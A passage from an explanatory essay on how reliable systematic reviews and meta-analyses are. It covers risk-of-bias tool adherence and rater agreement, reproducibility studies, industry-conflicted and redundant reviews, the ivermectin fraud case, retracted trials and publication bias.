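Of the 208 reviews, 12 had actually used the areas of the older tool. Another 59 did not say how many primary outcomes they had, so Minozzi and colleagues could not judge them. Of the remaining 137, 95 passed (69.3%), but 78 of those 95 had only one primary outcome, and such a review passed automatically if it made a single assessment per trial. The other 59 of the 137 had several primary outcomes, and only 17 of them passed (28.8%). Seven of those 17 were Cochrane reviews, although Cochrane had produced only 11 of the 208.

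The test was also lenient because it counted assessments without checking whether their answers were right. But the reviews date from 2019 to May 2021, when RoB 2 was new. Minozzi and colleagues suspect that many reviewers kept rating whole trials out of habit and did not read the new guidance carefully. If so, adherence may have improved since. Even so, a supervisor who read only "we used RoB 2" would have missed most of these errors.

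### Is the protocol or the reviewer at fault?

A defender of systematic reviews can accept all these findings and still blame poor adherence rather than the protocol, since we can't judge a protocol by reviews that didn't follow it.

Many known failures fit this defence. In *The problems with systematic reviews*, Uttley, Quintana and colleagues (2023) collected 485 articles and identified 67 kinds of problem in published reviews, which they grouped by whether they make a review less comprehensive, rigorous, transparent or objective. Sorting some of these problems by whether the protocol would have prevented them gives a different result.

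| Problem | Articles describing it | Would following the protocol prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| No registered or published plan | 64 | Yes |
| One reviewer working without double-checking | 48 | Yes |
| Flawed risk-of-bias assessment | 53 | Only if reviewers do the step well |
| Errors in calculating or combining effects | 28 | Only if reviewers do the step well |
| Poor-quality data from the original studies | 21 | No, though reviewers can flag it |
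| Review too slow or resource-intensive | 8 | No, and extra safeguards take longer |
| Methods too inflexible for a complex question | 7 | No |

The article counts show how often researchers have studied each problem, not how often it occurs. Uttley and colleagues warn that auditors tend to look for whatever the guidelines already mention, so the counts will under-represent failures of the guidelines themselves. Their list also includes redundant reviews and authors' conflicts of interest, and a team can follow every technical step without avoiding either.

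The update, *Yet another problem with systematic reviews* (Uttley, Weng and Falzon, 2024), raised the totals to 637 articles and 68 problems. The new problem is a lack of gender diversity among review authors. One supporting study found that Cochrane reviews with a woman as first or last author were more likely to report data on participants' sex. A team could follow every step of a protocol and still have this problem, unless the protocol covered who should be on the team.

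The update also includes evidence that distinguishes claimed from actual adherence. Most reviews whose authors said they had followed AMSTAR 2 were of critically low quality when assessors applied AMSTAR 2 to them. But in rehabilitation journals, reviews that covered more PRISMA items tended to have a lower risk of bias. Cochrane reviews, whose authors must follow standards that editors enforce, also score better. Both findings support the defence, but neither is conclusive. Cochrane's standards and the appraisal tools cover many of the same steps, so a Cochrane review will score well whether or not those steps make its conclusions more accurate.

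The defence also has a practical limit, because even if a protocol is good on paper, its users need to know if ordinary teams with ordinary budgets rarely manage to follow it. An AI system might do better where teams lack time or staff, since a second screening of 11,580 records takes it little effort. It would not have that advantage where reviewers misunderstood the guidance.

To tell whether errors come from the protocol or from failure to follow it, researchers would need to measure adherence from working records and compare each review's conclusion with a more reliable answer, such as the result of a later large trial. If poor adherence causes the errors, they should become rarer as adherence rises and nearly disappear among teams that followed every step properly. Any remaining errors would suggest a problem with the protocol or the studies it relies on. Careful teams may also be more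 skilled and better funded, so the strongest test would be an experiment that gives teams the same question and randomly assigns some to skip a given step, such as using a second screener.

Little research comes close to this. Of the 637 articles in the update, 77 examined whether a problem affected a review's results or interpretation, and 55 of those concluded that it probably did. Some of the 77 are letters or discussion pieces. Of the 36 that analysed how features of reviews relate to their results, 25 found an effect. These figures count articles, so they don't mean that most flawed reviews are wrong. Poor adherence to PRISMA is among the most frequently documented problems, but Uttley and colleagues found no article that had formally tested whether it changes a review's conclusions.

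## Do two teams using the same protocol reach the same result?

Two teams can follow the same protocol exactly and still reach different results, because written instructions leave some decisions to the people who use them. Researchers can test how much this matters by having a second team repeat a finished review. The second team can redo only the final calculation, to see whether the result is reproducible, or go back to the databases and trial reports, to see whether it is replicable. REPRISE, a project based largely at Monash University in Australia, has done both. Its studies draw on the 300 reviews from late 2020 whose reporting Nguyen and colleagues audited.

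### Recalculating the result

Teams agree most at the statistical step. In *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) excluded four reviews and examined the first meta-analysis in each of the others. They counted 175 of these meta-analyses as reproducible without rerunning them, because the review teams had used Cochrane's RevMan software, whose charts almost always show each trial's data and the statistical method.

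They tried to recalculate the other 121, and called a result fully reproducible if the pooled estimate and the width of its confidence interval were both within 10% of the original. Of these, 104 passed, 7 failed and 10 lacked usable data. No difference would have changed a reader's interpretation, because no effect switched direction and no result gained or lost statistical significance. Another 11 would have failed under a stricter limit of 5%, but most of the differences were tiny. Among the 30 meta-analyses that used the same kind of scale as the iron and fatigue result, about 95% of the differences were smaller than 0.01.

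Getting the information was harder. Nguyen and colleagues wrote to 118 authors for data or code, with up to three reminders, and 22 sent something. Two reviews had pooled only some of their trials and didn't identify the ones left out. Others described their method only as a "random-effects" model, which doesn't specify the calculation because statisticians have several ways of estimating how much true effects vary between trials.

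The team took each trial's figures from the review and did not compare them with the trial's own report. For the iron review, this kind of check would confirm that the four fatigue results pool to −0.38, but it would not catch a figure that a reviewer had copied wrongly.

### Repeating the search

Searches are much harder to repeat. Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, randomly selected 100 reviews added to MEDLINE, a large database of medical papers, in one month and tried to rerun all 453 of their database searches. The reviews gave too little information to attempt 162 of the searches, and another 17 would not run. A further 142 ran only after an expert had filled gaps or fixed mistakes, most often by working out which platform the reviewers had used. For another 44, the review did not say how many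 records the original search had found.

In 47 of the remaining 88 searches, the number of records came within 10% of the original. The other 41 differed by more than that, six of them by more than 1,000%. Only one of the 100 reviews had searches that the team could repeat in full.

Most of these failures came from poor reporting. The reviews appeared within about a year of the guidance that Rethlefsen and colleagues applied, so many authors would not have known about it. Counting records is also a crude test, because two searches can return the same number of records but different papers, or differ by hundreds of irrelevant papers and still both find every relevant trial. The team did not examine whether any review's conclusion would have changed.

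In the second REPRISE study, *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) removed much of the reporting problem by choosing ten reviews that had printed a full search strategy for every database. Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years' experience, could rerun 45 of the 46 searches. The original number of records was available for 43. One specialist's count differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 searches (58%), and the other's in 21 (49%).

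The specialists' results also differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of the 45 searches, although they used the same printed strategies. They suspected syntax errors, limits the reviewers had not mentioned, and different default settings across platforms. An AI system could avoid much of this trouble by saving the records it retrieved along with the query.

### Choosing studies and extracting data

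Teams agree more about which studies to include, at least once they have the full papers. In the study by Hamilton and colleagues, two experienced reviewers who had not seen the original results judged whether 185 papers belonged in the ten meta-analyses. Their joint decisions differed from the original ones on 13 papers (kappa = 0.82). Four of the disagreements arose because the study's coordinator had passed on incomplete or wrong criteria, and four because the published criteria were ambiguous. Three were the new reviewers' mistakes, and two remained unexplained.

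Agreement looks weaker when a team starts from raw search results. Pieper, Heß and Faggion (*A new method for testing reproducibility in systematic reviews was developed*, 2021) repeated a review of omega-3 supplements for people with chronic kidney disease, screening a random quarter of the records from their own searches. They disagreed with the original team on only eight of the 214 records (a kappa of about 0.74), but only 13 of the 17 papers each team included were the same. Pieper and colleagues could not explain any of the eight disagreements.

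The next step is to copy each trial's results. Hamilton and colleagues compared 46 results that both sides had extracted, and 19 (41%) differed for reasons other than trivial differences between software packages. Often, the two sides had read slightly different values off a graph, or the review had not said which result to use when a trial reported several. Few of the differences were plain errors by the original reviewers. A second team that did not know the iron reviewers' rule for choosing between fatigue scales could reasonably have picked another scale and got a different number.

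Plain errors do happen, though. Hamilton and colleagues mention a check of 201 reviews of adverse events that found mistakes in 17% of more than 10,000 extracted items. They also made one themselves: in citing the search study, they swapped the two numbers and reported that 41 searches, not 47, had given similar results. (Rethlefsen is an author of both papers.)

### Does the pooled result change?

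Hamilton and colleagues first recalculated the ten meta-analyses using only what the new reviewers had chosen and extracted without seeing the original results. Eight were not fully replicable, meaning that the estimate or the width of its confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%. The new reviewers then saw the original results, traced each discrepancy and corrected their own mistakes. After that, five were still not fully replicable.

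Few of the differences mattered much. Hamilton and colleagues called a difference meaningful if it changed the effect's direction or statistical significance. One of the ten met this test in the blinded stage, and none did after the corrections. That one came from the new team's mistaken decision about a single study, after the coordinator had failed to pass on a rule about length of follow-up.

The 10% limit is strict for small effects. For the iron review, a second team's fatigue estimate could fall between about −0.34 and −0.42, but its fitness estimate, originally 0.11, would have to fall between about 0.10 and 0.12. A fitness estimate of 0.13 would fail, even though no doctor would care about the difference between 0.11 and 0.13.

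Still, ten reviews are too few to establish much. The 95% confidence interval is 24% to 76% for the share that were not fully replicable after corrections, and 0% to 28% for the share with meaningful differences. The finding of no meaningful differences also depended on how the team handled estimated data. In one meta-analysis, leaving out figures the team had estimated from survival curves by an unreliable method made a significant result non-significant. In another, adding a study whose averages the team had to estimate reversed the direction of the effect. With both changes, two of the ten reviews had meaningful differences.

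The selection of reviews favoured replication too. Only ten of the 300 met the requirements, which included full search strategies, record counts and data for every trial in the meta-analysis. According to Nguyen and colleagues, only 34% of the 300 reported how they had prepared their data for pooling, so a team repeating a typical review would have to guess far more. The limit of ten studies per meta-analysis may have worked against replication, because a disagreement over one study changes the result of a small meta-analysis more than that of a large one.

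The study also did not test the whole review process, because the specialists' new searches did not feed into the new meta-analyses. The reviewers received only papers that the original team had included or had listed as excluded, so they could not include a trial that the original search had missed. They also used the original risk-of-bias ratings when a decision depended on those ratings. The study therefore shows that experienced people who start with roughly the same papers usually get roughly the same answer.

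An older reanalysis did look for missing trials, and its results were worse. *Errors in the conduct of systematic reviews of pharmacological interventions* (Ford, Guyatt and colleagues, 2010) redid eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Five reviews had included trials that broke the reviewers' own eligibility criteria, and six had missed eligible published trials, 17 in all. Every review contained data extraction errors, and 15 of the 16 pooled results were wrong to some degree. Correcting the errors shifted five results by at least 10% and changed whether another four were statistically significant.

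Significance changed in four of 16 results, which is a serious failure rate but may not be typical. Ford and colleagues studied reviews on a single topic, all from before mid-2008, and treated their own extraction as the correct one. Hamilton and colleagues applied their definition of a meaningful difference to two other reanalyses and got rates of 0% and under 10%. Statistical significance is also a crude measure, because a tiny change can move an interval from just excluding zero to just including it. With so few results in either study, Ford's four in 16 is statistically compatible with Hamilton's none in ten.

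So a second team will often get a somewhat different number but seldom the opposite answer. How often the difference matters depends heavily on how carefully the first team worked and how fully it reported its decisions.

### Rating risk of bias

The steps so far mostly involve finding, copying and calculating. A risk-of-bias rating requires more judgement, and agreement between teams is much lower.

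For *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (2014), Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues had a panel rate 109 physical therapy trials that Cochrane reviewers had already rated in 17 reviews. Both groups used Cochrane's older risk-of-bias tool. Two panel members rated each trial separately, without knowing Cochrane's ratings, and then agreed on a joint rating. The table shows how well the joint ratings matched Cochrane's and how well the two panel members agreed with each other.

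| What the raters judged | Kappa, panel against Cochrane | Kappa, within the panel |
|---|---|---|
| How the trial produced its random sequence | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Whether staff could foresee the next assignment | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Selective reporting of results | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Overall risk of bias | 0.02 | 0.55 |

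Overall, the panel and the Cochrane reviewers agreed about as often as chance would predict. The largest group of disagreements was 45 trials that Cochrane's reviewers rated "high" risk and the panel rated "unclear". These disagreements changed the assessment of whole meta-analyses. In ten of the 17, Cochrane's ratings implied that most of the evidence was at high risk of bias, while the panel's implied that the risk was unclear. For exercise as a treatment for hip osteoarthritis, Cochrane's ratings implied low risk and the panel's implied high risk.

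A kappa of 0.02 probably exaggerates how differently the two groups read the trials. Twelve of the 17 reviews did not make clear which outcome they were rating, so the groups may sometimes have judged different things. The panel had also written extra rules for itself, such as rating missing data as high risk whenever more than 20% of participants had dropped out. Such rules help members of a team agree with each other but can make their ratings differ from those of a team with different rules. The overall rating is high if any one area is rated high, so a single disagreement can change it.

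Cochrane has since replaced this tool with RoB 2, partly because studies had found only moderate reliability, as Sterne and colleagues noted, but early results for RoB 2 were no better. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, asked four raters to apply it independently to one outcome from each of 70 trials. Overall kappa was 0.16. It was 0.45 for the randomisation process but only 0.04 for departures from the intended treatment, in trials that measured the effect of being assigned to a treatment. The raters had substantial experience of systematic reviews and spent an average of 28 minutes on each outcome, so haste or the common misuse of RoB 2 probably doesn't explain the low agreement. However, they rated alone, and two reviewers on a real team would have discussed their differences.

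Agreement was better in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a later paper in which human reviewers re-rated 40 trials that Cochrane reviewers had already assessed with RoB 2. In the 20 trials assessed for the effect of assignment to treatment, the two groups gave the same overall rating in 17, compared with about ten expected by chance. In the other 20, assessed for the effect of adhering to treatment, they agreed every time because both groups rated every trial at high risk. Most of those trials had reported too little about adherence. Since these 20 ratings were identical, they don't help a reader decide which of the trials to believe.

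This disagreement doesn't show up in replications of pooled results, because the estimate can stay the same when the risk-of-bias ratings change. If a second team rated the four iron and fatigue trials at high risk of bias, it would still calculate −0.38. But it might lower the certainty of the evidence from moderate to low, and a guideline panel might then be less willing to recommend iron.

### Training and decision rules

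Practice and more specific instructions can greatly improve agreement on ratings. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned four doctoral students to two kinds of training before they rated 56 trials of treatments for knee osteoarthritis. All four heard a one-hour lecture. Two also received detailed rules and practised on ten papers with an experienced rater, for about eight hours in total. Across the areas of bias, kappa ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 for these two and from 0 to 0.38 for the other pair. With only two students in each group, some of the gap could be due to differences between the students.

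Instructions written for a single review can also help. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) had four raters use RoB 2 for a Cochrane review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a pilot on five studies, agreement was slightly worse than chance (overall kappa −0.15). The team then wrote a guide to answering each question for this disease and treatment. With the guide, kappa rose to 0.11 on the first five studies and was 0.42 on the remaining 11.

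The trial run and the guide took about 40 hours, but the average time per study fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. There was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Another review would need its own guide, and if two teams wrote separate guides for the same question, the members of each team might agree with each other but not with the other team.

Others think the tool itself is the problem. In *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025) criticise RoB 2 for its complicated algorithms, which use up to seven questions for a single area of bias, and for unfamiliar phrases such as "deviations from the intended intervention that arose because of the trial context". They propose a simpler tool with six core items. For most items, a rater first records what happened, such as whether participants were blinded, and then judges whether this created a risk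 of bias. Teams can give the factual question to a junior member and leave the judgement to someone more experienced.

That division would also suit supervising an AI system. A supervisor can check "the participants were not blinded" against a sentence in the trial report, but needs an argument to assess "this probably biased the result". However, Wang and colleagues are promoting their own tool, and they tested it by interviewing 15 junior reviewers and eight experts. They did not measure agreement between independent teams.

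Their development process also shows a drawback of simplicity. Four of the first five junior reviewers got an item on intention-to-treat analysis wrong, which means analysing participants in the group to which the trial assigned them, whatever treatment they received. The developers dropped it as a core item, moved part of it into the item on missing data, and made another part optional. Later testers rated the core items correctly. Removing a difficult question makes agreement easier, but the question may still matter for judging whether a trial's result is right.

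### Agreement is not correctness

The two intensively trained students agreed on all 56 trials about whether outcome assessors were blinded. But when da Costa and colleagues compared the students' answers with the joint ratings of two experienced assessors, kappa was only 0.41. If the experts were right, the students had learned to make the same mistakes, though the experts may sometimes have been wrong too. The experts used the same written instructions as the students, and one of them had taught the students, so even agreement with the experts partly measures how well the students had learned their teacher's approach.

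Some simple arithmetic shows how little agreement can establish. Suppose two raters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The chance that they agree is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

If two raters make independent errors and are each right 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of trials. They will agree just as often if each is wrong 90% of the time, because they will usually be wrong together. If their errors are not independent, because they had the same teacher or follow the same mistaken rule, they can agree on every trial at any level of accuracy.

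Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it sets a minimum on the teams' errors. When two teams give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of cases on which they disagree. The panel and the Cochrane reviewers gave different overall ratings to at least 45 of the 108 trials they could compare, or 42%. If each trial has a single correct rating, at least one group must have misrated 21% or more of the trials. Anyone who trains a model on such ratings has to choose which group's to use, and will teach it some mistakes either way.

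Steps that require less judgement can also be repeatable but contain errors. Rethlefsen and colleagues found 16 searches that were fully reported and repeatable to within 10%, but ten of them contained errors, such as typing mistakes or faulty search logic. A second team that copies a faulty search will miss the same trials as the first.

To find out whether ratings are correct, researchers need to compare them with something other than more ratings. They can check, for example, whether trials with a suspected flaw report larger benefits than trials without it. Armijo-Olivo and colleagues cite studies in which trials overstated benefits by an average of 18% when staff could foresee the next assignment, and by 9% when the trials lacked double-blinding, but they also cite studies in which the better-protected trials reported larger effects. Even a consistent average would not show whether a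 particular trial, such as one of the four on iron and fatigue, had overstated its result.

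## Can a review follow its protocol and still mislead?

Reviewers can follow every step of a protocol properly, agree with a second team about the answer, and still mislead their readers. The protocol covers how to answer a question but leaves the choice of question largely to the reviewers. They can also pool only the trials that other people have run and published.

### Choosing the question

Peter Kramer, a psychiatrist who read many meta-analyses of antidepressants while writing a book, told NPR in 2016 that reviewers comparing two very similar drugs could get any answer they wanted, depending on how they set up the study. (The interview is on the website of the Boston broadcaster GBH.) For example, they could compare a full dose of one drug with a low dose of the other, or include only trials too short for a side effect to appear. Registering the plan doesn't prevent this, because a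 team that chose a slanted question has no reason to change it. A supplement maker could register a review of iron and fatigue, follow the plan exactly, and report −0.38 accurately without mentioning constipation as a side effect.

John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies research methods, argued in *The Mass Production of Redundant, Misleading, and Conflicted Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* (2016) that interested parties now routinely produce misleading reviews. His main example was antidepressants for depression. He and his colleagues had found 185 meta-analyses on the subject, published over about seven years. Of these, 147 (79%) had some tie to industry, through funding or the authors' jobs or other interests. In 54, at least one author worked for the maker of a drug under review. Only one of those 54 included a negative statement about the drug in its abstract's conclusions,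 compared with 57 of the other 131 (44%).

This doesn't show that company employees calculated anything wrongly. They may have asked narrower questions, such as whether a drug works at all, that gave them less to warn about. But a doctor who reads only abstracts will come away with a very different impression depending on who wrote them.

In Retraction Watch's *We have an epidemic of deeply flawed meta-analyses, says John Ioannidis* (2016), Ioannidis said that companies once paid prominent academics to praise their products, turned to influencing trials when doctors began to trust trials more, and have now moved on to meta-analyses for the same reason. Pfizer declined NPR's request for an interview but said it shares trial data with outside researchers so they can do their own meta-analyses. Sharing data helps independent teams, but it doesn't affect what the company's own reviewers conclude.

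Kramer saw similar slanting by academics who had no sponsor but were attached to the idea that placebos work as well as antidepressants. Alfred Berg, who had chaired a committee on standards for such research, told NPR it was reasonable to say that scientists with clear financial conflicts should not produce these reviews, but he did not expect that to happen in his lifetime. That rule would still allow reviews by the academics Kramer described.

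### How many reviews are any use?

Ioannidis also thought there were far too many reviews. Between 1991 and 2014, the number of systematic reviews published each year rose by 2,728% and the number of meta-analyses by 2,635%, much faster than the number of trials. He estimated that only about 3% of the meta-analyses now being produced are both sound and clinically useful. By his estimate, another 20% are never published, 27% are redundant, 20% have irreparable flaws, 13% are misleading genetics studies of a largely abandoned kind, and 17% are decent but not useful.

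He got these shares by combining surveys of particular problems with his own judgement, not by grading a random sample of meta-analyses for usefulness. The 3% is what remains after the other categories are subtracted, so a small change in them can change it a lot. If 24% were redundant instead of 27%, the useful share would double. The figure also isn't an error rate, since a redundant meta-analysis may be correct.

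Page and Moher (2016) largely agreed with Ioannidis in *Mass production of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, a commentary the journal published alongside his paper. They and their colleagues had counted 682 systematic reviews indexed in a single month of 2014. Page and Moher blamed incentives, since promotion committees count publications and journals gain citations from reviews. To reduce redundancy, they proposed living reviews, which a research community keeps up to date on a public website instead of publishing a new article each time. Ioannidis liked the idea but wanted to go further by having teams plan their trials together from the start so that they could pool the results.

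Transplant Evidence's *The explosion of systematic reviews* objected to dismissing the 17%, disputing that an inconclusive review is useless. A review that finds too little evidence can show funders which trial to pay for next. Puljak and Lund (2023) recount a later, blunter exchange in *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews*. Chevret and colleagues compared the promise of systematic reviews to alchemy, and Annane and colleagues replied that medicine has no alternative, even though some reviews are flawed. Ioannidis is closer to the second group than the title of his paper suggests. He told Retraction Watch that careful reviews by people without an agenda are not a problem at all.

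Newer counts support his complaint about redundancy. By 2019 researchers were publishing nearly 80 systematic reviews a day, according to *Evidence-based health policy in Germany*, and that was before AI systems could draft them. *Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews* mentions 57 meta-analyses of one class of anticoagulant for one use, all with a comprehensive search and a risk-of-bias assessment. Raine and Khouja, in *Exploring duplication in reviews of Long COVID*, compared 112 reviews from the first three years of the pandemic on how common lasting symptoms are after COVID-19. The reviews had very similar aims, and 26 had literature search cutoffs between January and April 2021.

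Registration is meant to prevent this, but it depends on people looking at the register. Beresford, Walker and Stewart, in *Extent and nature of duplication in PROSPERO using COVID-19-related registrations*, found that 138 of 1,054 registrations came after someone had already registered a similar review. Fourteen of the duplicates were about hydroxychloroquine. On the registration form, 85 of the 138 teams had ticked a box saying their review was not similar to any other. Some later said they had searched the register and found nothing. When Beresford and colleagues repeated the more specific of those searches, every one brought up the earlier reviews.

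Some repetition is valuable, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes. David Moher once suggested that two or three reviews of the same question are reasonable and four or more are too many. Puljak and Lund note that researchers have no agreed definition of redundancy. They consider a repeat justified if the first review used poor methods, or if the new team openly presents its work as a replication or an update and explains why it is needed. This seems a better test than a number, because it depends on whether the second team is checking anything. For example, *Assessment of Redundant Meta-Analyses on Catheter Ablation of Atrial Fibrillation* recounts how the cardiologist Milton Packer compared 14 meta-analyses of a heart procedure with the original trial reports and found numerous errors in how the reviewers had obtained and analysed the data. His check was probably more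 useful than another meta-analysis would have been.

Reviews that share most of their trials also provide much less independent confirmation than their number suggests. *Probiotics in Irritable Bowel Syndrome* (2026) includes a measure of this for 18 recent reviews, which cited trials 614 times in total but covered only 202 different trials. A standard index of overlap is

overlap = (N − r) / (r × c − r)

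where N is the total number of citations, r the number of different trials and c the number of reviews. It is 0 if no trial appears in more than one review and 1 if every review includes every trial. Here it is (614 − 202) / (202 × 18 − 202), or 12%, which counts as high. Some pairs of reviews shared most of their trials, so where their conclusions differed, the likely cause was a choice of method, such as which outcomes to pool. A reader with an agenda can then cite whichever review suits it.

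### Ivermectin and a trial that fell apart

In another interview, Retraction Watch's *Evidence based medicine has been hijacked* (2016), Ioannidis worried that a systematic review of biased studies gives them "another seal of authority". In 2021, reviews of ivermectin lent authority to a trial whose data could not be trusted.

Ivermectin is a drug for parasitic infections that also inhibits the COVID-19 virus in the laboratory, though only at high concentrations. In one of the largest early trials, Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt reported two deaths among 200 patients on ivermectin and 24 among 200 on the comparison treatment, or 92% fewer deaths. They posted the results as a preprint, before peer review, and several teams included them in meta-analyses. Bryant, Lawrie and colleagues pooled 15 trials in *Ivermectin for Prevention and Treatment of COVID-19 Infection* (2021) and estimated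 that the risk of death on ivermectin was 0.38 times the risk without it (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.73). They rated that evidence as moderately certain.

Jack Lawrence, a student in London, then obtained the Egyptian trial's data file. It listed patients who had apparently died before the trial began and contained duplicate blocks of records. The website hosting the preprint withdrew it on 14 July 2021.

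Even a review that followed Cochrane's guidance had included the trial. *Ivermectin for Prophylaxis and Treatment of COVID-19* (Cruciani, Pati and colleagues, 2021) covered 11 randomised trials with 2,436 participants, assessed their risk of bias and graded the certainty of the evidence. Cruciani explained in *Correction* that the team did not know about the withdrawal when it submitted the review a month later, in August. Cochrane's steps gave readers some protection, because the review rated the certainty of the evidence low or very low. The team gave that rating because most of the trials had weak designs. Nobody on the team had suspected false data.

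Andrew Hill's group reported a large survival benefit from ivermectin in a meta-analysis, then withdrew and redid it. In *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington sorted the trials by quality. The benefit was borderline once they left out potentially fraudulent trials, and close to nothing once they also left out those at high risk of bias. The evidence on prevention was just as thin. In *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* (2022), Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues found only four trials and rated one potentially fraudulent and two at high risk of bias.

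Many more trials have finished since. A 2026 meta-analysis of 40 of them, *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, estimates the relative risk of death at 0.94 for hospital patients (0.74 to 1.20) and 0.88 for outpatients (0.55 to 1.42). Both intervals leave room for a modest benefit, but the one for hospital patients rules out a relative risk near 0.38.

Some of the early benefit may have been real but irrelevant to most patients. Ivermectin kills *Strongyloides*, an intestinal worm common in parts of the tropics, and steroids given for severe COVID-19 can make a symptomless infection with the worm fatal. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* excluded trials suspected of fraud and pooled 12 others with 3,901 patients. The effect on deaths varied with how common the worm was, with no sign of a benefit where it was rare. If this explanation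 is right, reading only the pooled result would have misled a doctor in Norway, where the worm is rare, even if every trial had been honest.

### Retracted trials in general

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, tried to measure how often this happens. The study, known as VITALITY, began with 1,330 retracted trials. Other researchers had pooled 312 of them in 847 systematic reviews. The team recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews, first as published and then without the retracted trials.

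Removing the retracted trials changed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, its statistical significance in 16.0%, and both in 3.9%. In 15.7%, the size of the effect changed by more than half. Meta-analyses with few trials were the most vulnerable, and in 5% of the affected meta-analyses every trial had been retracted. About one in six of the affected meta-analyses came from Cochrane reviews, so careful methods did not keep the retracted trials out.

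These are some of the worst cases.

| Comparison and outcome | With retracted trials | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Droperidol against granisetron, nausea (relative risk) | 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77), 19 trials | 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33), 3 trials |
| Droperidol against placebo, dizziness (relative risk) | 1.01 (0.40 to 2.54), 8 trials | No trials left |
| ACE inhibitors against placebo, walking distance (difference in metres) | 126 (−95 to 346), 4 trials | −47 (−71 to −24), 2 trials |

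The percentages apply only to meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial, and most do not. They also mix the effect of false data with the effect of having less data, because dropping any trial from a small meta-analysis can change whether its result is statistically significant. Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials of similar size for comparison, but one of their results suggests that the loss of data matters. Significance changed in 15.7% of meta-analyses whose retracted trials had data problems and in 16.0% of those whose trials were retracted for other reasons, such as problems with peer review. If false data were the main cause, the first figure should be higher than the second.

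The effect on patients is harder to trace. The team found 157 guideline documents that drew on the 68 most seriously affected reviews, but a guideline can cite a review without relying on the affected result. For example, one anaesthetists' guideline cited a review but did not use its affected comparison of droperidol and granisetron.

But journals retract only some unreliable trials, and they do so slowly. Half of the retracted trials had been in print for more than 21 months before retraction.

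### Screening trials for trustworthiness

A risk-of-bias assessment won't reliably catch an invented trial, because assessors judge the reported methods, and someone who makes up patients can also make up a flawless randomisation procedure. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate tool for this problem.

With INSPECT-SR, a reviewer works through up to 21 checks in four groups. The first group covers retractions and other notices published after the trial. The others cover how the researchers ran and registered the trial, the text and figures of the report, and whether the results are plausible. The reviewer then judges whether the trial raises no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. The developers recommend that two people do this independently for every eligible trial, before anyone extracts data or assesses risk of bias. The team should exclude trials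 that raise serious concerns, and calculate the result with and without those that raise some concerns.

The developers started with 76 possible checks and narrowed them down through a two-round expert survey and a series of meetings. Forty people then tried the draft and took a median of 45 minutes per trial. At that speed, two people screening all 18 iron trials would need about 27 hours between them. Almost all the testers thought their judgements were reasonable, but the testing did not measure whether they were right, or whether two people would reach the same verdict on the same trial. The tool has no fixed rule for turning the checks into a verdict, which is a reason to expect disagreement. Wilkinson and colleagues deliberately left this to judgement because an oddity in a report may be an honest mistake, and they warn users not to treat a bad rating as an accusation of fraud.

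### Trials that nobody published

Publication bias is also a problem of bad inputs, but here the problem is missing trials. Suppose forty teams test a useless treatment in small trials, and each result has a standard error of 0.25. By chance, about twenty will get a result in the treatment's favour. If only those twenty publish, their results will average about 0.2, because the positive half of a normal distribution has a mean of about 0.8 standard errors. Even if every trial was honest and well designed, a reviewer who finds all twenty and pools them correctly will estimate an effect of about 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.31, when the true effect is zero.

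If the trials were larger, with standard errors of 0.05, the same habit would produce an average effect of only 0.04. Reviewers therefore check whether small trials show bigger effects than large ones. A gap suggests that some small trials are missing, but it may also arise because small trials enrol sicker patients or deliver the treatment more carefully. The check is only worth doing with at least ten or so trials, so it can't be used for the four on iron and fatigue.

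Usually nobody knows which trials are missing from the journals, but drug regulators sometimes do, because companies must submit their trials to get a drug approved. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) files for 74 antidepressant trials. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies had published 37 of these. Of the other 36, companies had left 22 unpublished and had published 11 in a way that made them look positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 positive.

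The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data, but the journal articles made the average effect look about a third larger. So even an author with no ties to industry who relied on published reports would have overstated the benefit. Searching trial registers, as the iron reviewers did, can reveal that a trial took place, but this doesn't help much if the researchers never post the results.

### Reviews against large trials

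One way to see how much these problems matter is to compare meta-analyses with large trials that finished later. *Discrepancies between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials* (LeLorier, Grégoire and colleagues, 1997) compared 12 trials from four leading journals, each with at least 1,000 patients, with 19 earlier meta-analyses on the same questions, covering 40 outcomes. The large trials confirmed 68% of the significant benefits that meta-analyses had found, and also found no significant benefit in 67% of the cases where the meta-analyses had found none. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.35.

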